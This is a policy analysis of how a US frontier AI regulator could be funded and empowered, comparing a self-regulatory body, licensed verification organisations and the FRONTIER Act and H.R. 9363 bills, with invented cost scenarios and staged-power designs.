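The IVOs in the FRONTIER Act are less exposed, because they report their findings and public officials decide how to respond. Kalkar and colleagues' proposal is riskier on one point, because it includes an arbitration authority whose decisions on access to information would be final and binding. Under American law, such a body would probably have to be public or subject to a public agency's review.

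### The objection from the Appointments Clause

The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, has a more basic objection to Thomas's plan. In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, Morgan (2026) argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional because its staff enforce federal law without being appointed as the Constitution's Appointments Clause requires. Under that clause, the president must nominate senior federal officers and the Senate must confirm them, but Congress may let the president, a court or the head of a department appoint lesser ones. The foundation made the same argument in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

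This objection concerns who holds the power, so government approval of the SRO's rules does not answer it. The usual reply is that FINRA is a private company whose managers are not federal officers. Courts have generally accepted this, though the *Alpine* ruling left the Appointments Clause question open. That argument might be harder to make for an AI body that Congress designed from scratch than for FINRA, which grew out of an association of brokers.

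The objection also challenges Thomas's main argument for an SRO. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, he thinks the best remaining way to protect AI oversight from politics is a board that the president cannot dismiss. If the courts agreed with Morgan, the board's governors would need a public appointment, and the president would have to be able to control them.

In 2010 the Supreme Court accepted that the SEC could appoint the PCAOB's members, but struck down the strict limits on dismissing them. The PCAOB kept its industry funding and its own pay scales. An AI regulator designed the same way could still hire expensive engineers without using taxpayers' money, although it would have little protection from the president.

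### What the public supervisor still has to do

Both models need a public agency with its own powers, staff and money. The table lists the agency's main tasks under Thomas's SRO and the FRONTIER Act's system of IVOs.

| | With an SRO | With licensed IVOs |
|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | Update the threshold for membership | Review the thresholds for developers |
| **Control of private bodies** | Veto unsuitable governors; inspect and penalise the SRO | Grant and revoke licences |
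| **Rules** | Approve, request or replace the SRO's rules | Write minimum requirements for safety plans and assessments |
| **Money** | Approve the SRO's budget | Check how IVOs earn their money and enforce conflict-of-interest rules |
| **Checking the work** | Hear appeals; examine how well the SRO supervises | Read reports, order repeat assessments and settle disputes over redactions |
| **Serious cases** | Impose large fines and suspend models | Issue emergency orders; the attorney general sues for penalties |
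| **Work outside the private system** | Set rules for open-weight models and keep a register of those it has cleared | Receive incident reports from all frontier developers |

An invented example gives a rough idea of the government's costs with IVOs. Suppose six developers qualify and five organizations apply for licences. Officials spend 1,000 hours on each application, 300 on each of twelve reports and 3,000 on repeating each of three assessments. The total is 17,600 hours, which would take about 12 people at the NRC's average for direct work hours per person. At top federal pay, they would cost about $3.2 million a year, excluding lawyers, computing power and emergency staff. This is much cheaper than having the government assess every developer itself, but still almost a third of CAISI's current budget.

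Neither plan says clearly where this money would come from. Thomas's levy pays for the SRO, but he proposes no similar source for its supervisor. The FRONTIER Act charges large developers a registration fee, which may only cover the cost of keeping the register.

Developers' duties under section 5 of the FRONTIER Act start a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO that has room for a client. If Congress passed the Act without funding the licensing office, there would be no staff to process applications, and those duties might never begin. Under Thomas's plan, the SRO could collect its levy and write rules even if its government supervisor were unfunded, but the supervisor would have to approve the rules without being able to judge them. A developer could then argue in court that the government's approval was only a formality.

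## Whether to legislate powers and funding together

In June 2026 two members of the US House of Representatives published a draft law that would give one AI office duties, powers and money. By late July they had moved its main parts into separate bills. One would fund an office without giving it any powers. Powers would go to a different office under the other bill, which provides almost no money.

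### From one draft to separate bills

Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* as a discussion draft on 4 June. One section would have written CAISI into law and given it 27 duties, from testing American and foreign models to licensing IVOs. It would have authorized $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, about ten times CAISI's present budget. CAISI could have hired any number of technical specialists at salaries as high as the vice president's. It could also have charged IVOs and large developers for the cost of its work, and spent those fees without a further vote.

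Only the fees were protected funding, since Congress would still have had to appropriate the $100 million. CAISI would have had to set the fees through a rule with public comment before collecting them, so it would have needed taxpayers' money to get started.

The draft ran to 269 pages. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the drafters split it by committee because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The Science Committee handles a separate bill for CAISI, H.R. 9363. The safety rules for developers became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* praised the seven weeks from draft to bill as fast for Congress.

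The table compares the June draft with the two bills, using the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) and the FRONTIER Act as introduced in the House.

| | June draft | H.R. 9363 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Office** | CAISI | CAISI, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation | New Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| **Main duties** | Test models, write guidance, license IVOs | Test models, support voluntary standards, track progress | Write rules, review developers' reports, license IVOs |
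| **Authorized sum** | $100 million a year for three years | $20 million a year for six years | None |
| **Fees** | Up to the full cost of the office's work | None | Cost of registering large developers only |
| **Special pay** | No limit on numbers | Up to 15 people | None |
| **Expiry of the office's section** | Three years after enactment | Five years after enactment | None |

H.R. 9363 expressly denies CAISI's director the power to make or enforce rules. It also forbids any government to use information that a company shares with CAISI to regulate that company's related activity. The Under Secretary therefore could not rely on what developers had told CAISI's testers in confidence. The FRONTIER Act does not mention CAISI, so the new office would have to rebuild much of CAISI's expertise.

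### What the FRONTIER Act asks of an office without a budget

The FRONTIER Act defines the Under Secretary as an official whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints, but no section sets up an office or lets it hire staff outside the normal rules. Trahan's office described CAISI's duties, funding, fees and pay in one paragraph of its *Section-by-Section Summary* of the June draft. Its *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act does not mention funding.

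The Under Secretary would still have to complete five tasks within 180 days of enactment: the three sets of rules whose timetable already looked tight, and two confidential reporting systems.

| Due within 180 days | If nobody does the work |
|---|---|
| Minimum requirements for developers' safety plans | Large developers still have to publish plans within a year, but only the Act's general list of topics applies |
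| Rules for licensing IVOs | No IVO gets a licence, so no developer has to hire one |
| Criteria for significant changes to a model or safety plan | Developers judge for themselves which changes count |
| A system for reporting serious incidents | Developers have 72 hours to report an incident but nowhere to send the report |
| A system for reporting catastrophic risks | Large developers cannot file their regular summaries of risks from internal models |

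Some of the Act would work without the Under Secretary. Developers would have to publish a report on each new frontier model from the day the Act took effect, and the attorney general could sue those that did not for up to $1 million a day. But starting a year after enactment, a large developer would face a penalty of $10,000 a day if it operated a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement with the Under Secretary and paying a fee. Even companies willing to comply would be unable to do so if the office had not set up the register.

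The strongest power would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Defying the order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The Secretary would need staff to use this power. A developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence, with a decision due within 30 days. A final order would last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new written finding.

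The Act also makes this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. They could no longer use another law, such as export controls, for that purpose. If the new office lacked the engineers to support an emergency order, the government could be less able to stop a dangerous model than it was before the Act.

The states would lose powers too. As introduced, the Act bars them from imposing new duties on developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, and Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The Act does not delay this ban until the federal office is ready, so the ban could displace a New York office funded by developers before the federal replacement has any staff.

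### The bills by December 2026

The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). After the break-in at Hugging Face, one of its cosponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, called for a committee vote in September and for new rules on containing models, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). By mid-September, eleven bills from the package had cleared the Science Committee, but none had reached the floor. Obernolte was then hoping for a hearing in November and said the separate bills could become one again in time for a floor vote in December.

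Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November. It would override only state laws that protect the public less well than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). This would reduce the harm from an underfunded federal office, because New York's office could keep operating. Lau and colleagues add that the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Neither account mentions money for the Under Secretary, and the revised bill's text had not appeared by 26 November.

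Other members have competing proposals:

- Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems. The department would have only 90 days to write its first rules.
- The American AI Security Act, from Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would make developers submit their models to the National Security Agency before release.
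- Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a SAFE AI Act in November.

If Congress passed several of these bills, the Departments of Commerce and Homeland Security and the National Security Agency would each need people who understand frontier models, and would compete for the same few specialists. A single office would need only one set of tests and secure rooms.

### The case for one law

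The argument for legislating powers and funding together is that each makes the other more useful, that drafting them together shows what the regulator's duties will cost, and that lawmakers who pass one may not return to pass the other.

A regulator's powers and funding each make the other more effective at deterring breaches. If hiring more inspectors raises the chance of detecting a breach by 20 percentage points, the expected penalty rises by $200,000 when the fine is $1 million and by $18 million when it is $90 million. The Convention on Nuclear Safety reflects the same idea by requiring governments to give their regulators both authority and resources.

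The UK AISI has funding but no compulsory powers, and it still finds real faults in AI models, so one can be useful without the other. Even if a regulator ultimately needs both, a second law could supply the missing one a year later.

The premise about costs is that a legislator who has to name a sum will first estimate the work. Suppose that each of the FRONTIER Act's three sets of rules takes 5,000 staff hours, and that officials spend 50 hours on each of 40 risk summaries a year. Adding the 17,600 hours estimated earlier for overseeing IVOs gives 34,600 hours. At the NRC's average number of direct work hours per employee, that would take about 23 people, who would cost some $6.3 million at top federal pay. Two secure reporting systems and a team on call for emergencies could bring this rough total to $10 million, which is CAISI's entire budget.

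Lawmakers can learn what a regulator's powers would cost without putting powers and funding in the same bill, because the Congressional Budget Office normally estimates a bill's cost after a committee approves it. But if the bill doesn't specify an amount of funding, nobody has to act on the estimate.

The last premise matters most, because without it a second law could always fill the gap. Congress cut the SEC's funding during the 1990s boom and gave the CFTC too little money after widening its mandate in 2010. The urgency about AI in the summer led to calls for fast action, including one announced in September in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). By November, much of the debate in Congress had turned to AI chip exports.

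Interest in AI may last longer than interest in swaps did. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The law firm also warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Voters who demand action on AI may be satisfied with a strict-sounding law even if it provides little funding. So lasting public interest would make a second law more likely, but that law still might not address salaries.

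### The case for two laws

The most practical objection is that Congress divides its work among committees that each guard their own subject. House rules generally forbid committees other than Appropriations to put appropriations in their bills. In November, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. The bills that stayed within one committee's jurisdiction advanced faster.

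However, committee boundaries do not explain why the FRONTIER Act has no budget. The committees that write regulatory laws can authorize a sum, as the June draft did, and can make companies pay the cost of regulating them. A levy that raised more than that cost would count as a tax, which would bring in another committee. Fees that an office can spend without a yearly vote count as new spending under budget rules, but the fees can offset that spending. The ADVANCE Act changed both the NRC's fees and its mandate.

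Obernolte used the argument about unknown costs when he withdrew his $100 million amendment for CAISI. It also makes sense for H.R. 9363 to name a smaller sum than the June draft, because the bill leaves out the licensing of IVOs. But when the licensing moved to the FRONTIER Act, none of the other $80 million moved with it. If the cost is hard to estimate, a flexible budget makes more sense than no budget.

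Another concern is democratic control. When the Supreme Court upheld the CFPB's funding in 2024, Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that the arrangement let a powerful agency pay for its own agenda without control by Congress. This is a serious objection to funding that needs no yearly vote, but a law that covers both powers and funding can still require one. The June draft's $100 million, for example, would have needed an appropriation every year.

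Guaranteed money can also preserve a badly written mandate. The 27 duties in the June draft included listing occupations that need more AI training and looking for ways to use AI against fraud. Those may be worthwhile, but an office with a secure budget could have spent years on them while its model testing fell behind. The draft's three-year limit would have forced Congress to review the mandate, though at the risk of ending the useful duties too.

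Supporters of separate laws could also argue for passing the money first. In Huber and McCarty's model, legislators gain more from giving tasks to a capable agency, so Congress might later give powers to a well-funded testing office. If it never did, the country would still have a useful testing office. Passing the powers first is riskier because, if the money never came, the FRONTIER Act as introduced would create duties that nobody could carry out and prevent states from filling the gap.

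H.R. 9363 could start a money-first approach. It allows but does not require the Secretary of Commerce to study whether CAISI should have more authority and funding, and to send the study to Congress. The bill also does not require Congress to vote on the results. As long as the FRONTIER Act gives the powers to a different office, money spent on CAISI's expertise would do little to prepare that office to use them.

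### Duties that wait for money or staff

Lawmakers can put powers and funding in one law but have parts of it take effect later. Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act, for example, delays developers' duty to hire an IVO until one has been licensed. This is fair to developers, who could not comply sooner, but opponents could block the duty by keeping the licensing office unfunded.

A law can reduce this risk by making only the regulator's work depend on money. Developers would have to keep test results and report incidents from a fixed date in any case. The regulator's duty could grow with its budget. If B is the budget, F the fixed costs and c the cost of one evaluation, the law could require the office to evaluate at least

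n = (B − F) / c

models a year, starting with the most capable. An office with $18 million, fixed costs of $8 million and evaluations at $1 million each would owe ten. Its managers could not blame a small budget for doing nothing, and a court would not have to enforce an impossible duty.

Lawmakers must also decide what happens when the regulator misses a deadline. The American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30 more. If the agency missed the deadline, the developer could release the model, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If the agency had staff for 20 reviews a year and developers submitted 30 models, ten could be released without a completed review, and a budget cut would increase that number.

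If the law instead made developers wait, a shortage of reviewers would cost them sales. This would give them a strong reason to lobby for a larger budget for the regulator, or to pay fees for faster reviews as drug companies do. But they would also have a reason to press for hurried approvals. A hostile administration could also block a company by leaving reviewers' posts empty. As a compromise, the law could let a developer launch to a limited group of users if the regulator misses its deadline, with wider release only after the review is complete.

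### Powers in stages and outside reviews

A regulator could start with the power to demand information, which requires few resources and would help lawmakers estimate how much other work there is. The power to evaluate models could follow once the regulator had enough staff, and the power to write detailed rules once it knew what good practice looked like. The EU did something similar by delaying the Commission's power to enforce its rules until a year after they began to apply to developers.

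The main danger of granting powers in stages is that a serious accident may happen before the last stage. An emergency power to halt a model could exist from the start, with an existing office such as CAISI providing the technical evidence until the new office is ready. Each stage could begin on a fixed date or when the office passes a readiness test. A fixed date is hard to block, but the office may not have the staff it needs by then. A readiness test avoids that problem, but officials who want to stay inactive can keep failing it. Lawmakers could combine the two, so that a power takes effect when an outside reviewer confirms that the office is ready, or after two years at the latest.

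GAO could be that reviewer. The FRONTIER Act already requires it to report every year on whether there are enough IVOs to meet demand. The bill does not require the same analysis of the Under Secretary's office, but adding it would be easy. GAO could divide the staff hours that the office's duties require by the hours its budget pays for. A result of 2 would mean that the office could do only half its work, and lawmakers could then add money or remove duties. The June draft and H.R. 9363 instead have CAISI or the Commerce Department report on its own staff shortage. Officials there know the most about the problem, but they have an interest in a bigger budget or, under a hostile administration, in denying that they need one.

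The budget can have a guaranteed part and a voted part. A levy could fund work that must never stop, such as receiving incident reports and supporting emergency orders. Congress would vote each year on funding for evaluations and research. It could still restrain an office it distrusted, but failing to pass a spending bill would not stop the office from receiving incident reports.

### One invented office over three years

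Suppose an AI office needs $10 million a year for fixed costs, including rule-writing and its reporting system. Before it can evaluate any model, it must spend a year and $20 million designing tests and building secure rooms. After that, each evaluation costs $1 million. Developers will have 20 models for the office to evaluate in the second year and 50 in the third, but lawmakers do not know about the increase because most of the additional models are for internal use.

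In the joint design, one law gives the office all its powers and a fixed levy of $30 million a year. In the separate design, the office gets its powers immediately and its money through yearly votes, which come late. In the staged design, the office starts with $10 million and the power to demand information. It gains the power to evaluate in the second year, and a formula then raises its budget in line with the number of models developers report.

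| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Models evaluated | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Joint** | $30 million; writes rules and prepares tests | $30 million; evaluates 20 of 20 | $30 million; evaluates 20 of 50 | 40 of 70 | $90 million |
| **Separate** | No money, because a stopgap law bars new work | $10 million; writes rules | $30 million; prepares tests | 0 of 70 | $40 million |
| **Staged** | $10 million; writes rules and collects reports | $30 million; prepares tests | $60 million; evaluates 50 of 50 | 50 of 70 | $100 million |

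Only the joint office evaluates any models in the second year, so it does best if a dangerous model appears early. The staged office does best if one appears in the third year, because it learned about the internal models in time to budget for them. The separate office spends $40 million without evaluating any models, because its funding always lags behind its duties.

The result for the separate office depends on assuming that Congress votes slowly. If Congress appropriated $30 million in the second year and $60 million in the third, the separate office would evaluate all 50 of the third year's models, as many as the staged office, for $10 million less. But Congress would have to decide on the $60 million long before seeing a full year of reports.

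The fixed levy can also be too large. If only five models a year needed evaluation, developers would pay the joint office $30 million for $15 million of work in each of the last two years. The law granted the office its powers and funding together, but it fixed the amount before anyone knew the workload.

Combining the joint and staged designs gives the best coverage. One law would grant both powers and funding, pay for test preparation in the first year, and then tie the budget to the number of reported models. The office would cost $30 million in each of the first two years and $60 million in the third, and would evaluate all 70 models for a total of $120 million. That is $20 million more than the staged design, and it pays for 20 more evaluations in the year when the staged office could do none. The staged office started preparing too late, which lawmakers can avoid by funding preparation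 before the power to evaluate takes effect.

### How ownership, speed and secrecy affect the choice

A regulator of slow-changing public facilities could manage with separate laws for powers and funding more easily than an AI regulator, because its officials would already know what to inspect and a two-year delay would matter less. Frontier AI differs in three ways, each of which gives lawmakers some reason to combine the two and some reason to leave part of the design open.

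| | Reason to legislate together | Reason to stage or keep a vote | Design that fits both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Private ownership** | Developers can refuse access, and withhold voluntary payments, until a law compels them | Two or three large payers could gain influence over a regulator that depends on their money | A right of access and a compulsory levy in one law, with part of the budget from taxpayers |
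| **Speed** | By the time a second law provides the money, developers may have replaced their models several times | Duties and sums that suit today's models soon become outdated | Powers and a basic budget from the start, with a capped formula for growth |
| **Secrecy** | Without staff who can check confidential records, a power to demand them achieves little | Lawmakers cannot estimate the workload until developers report their internal models | Funded reporting first, then evaluations, with cleared GAO staff checking the workload |
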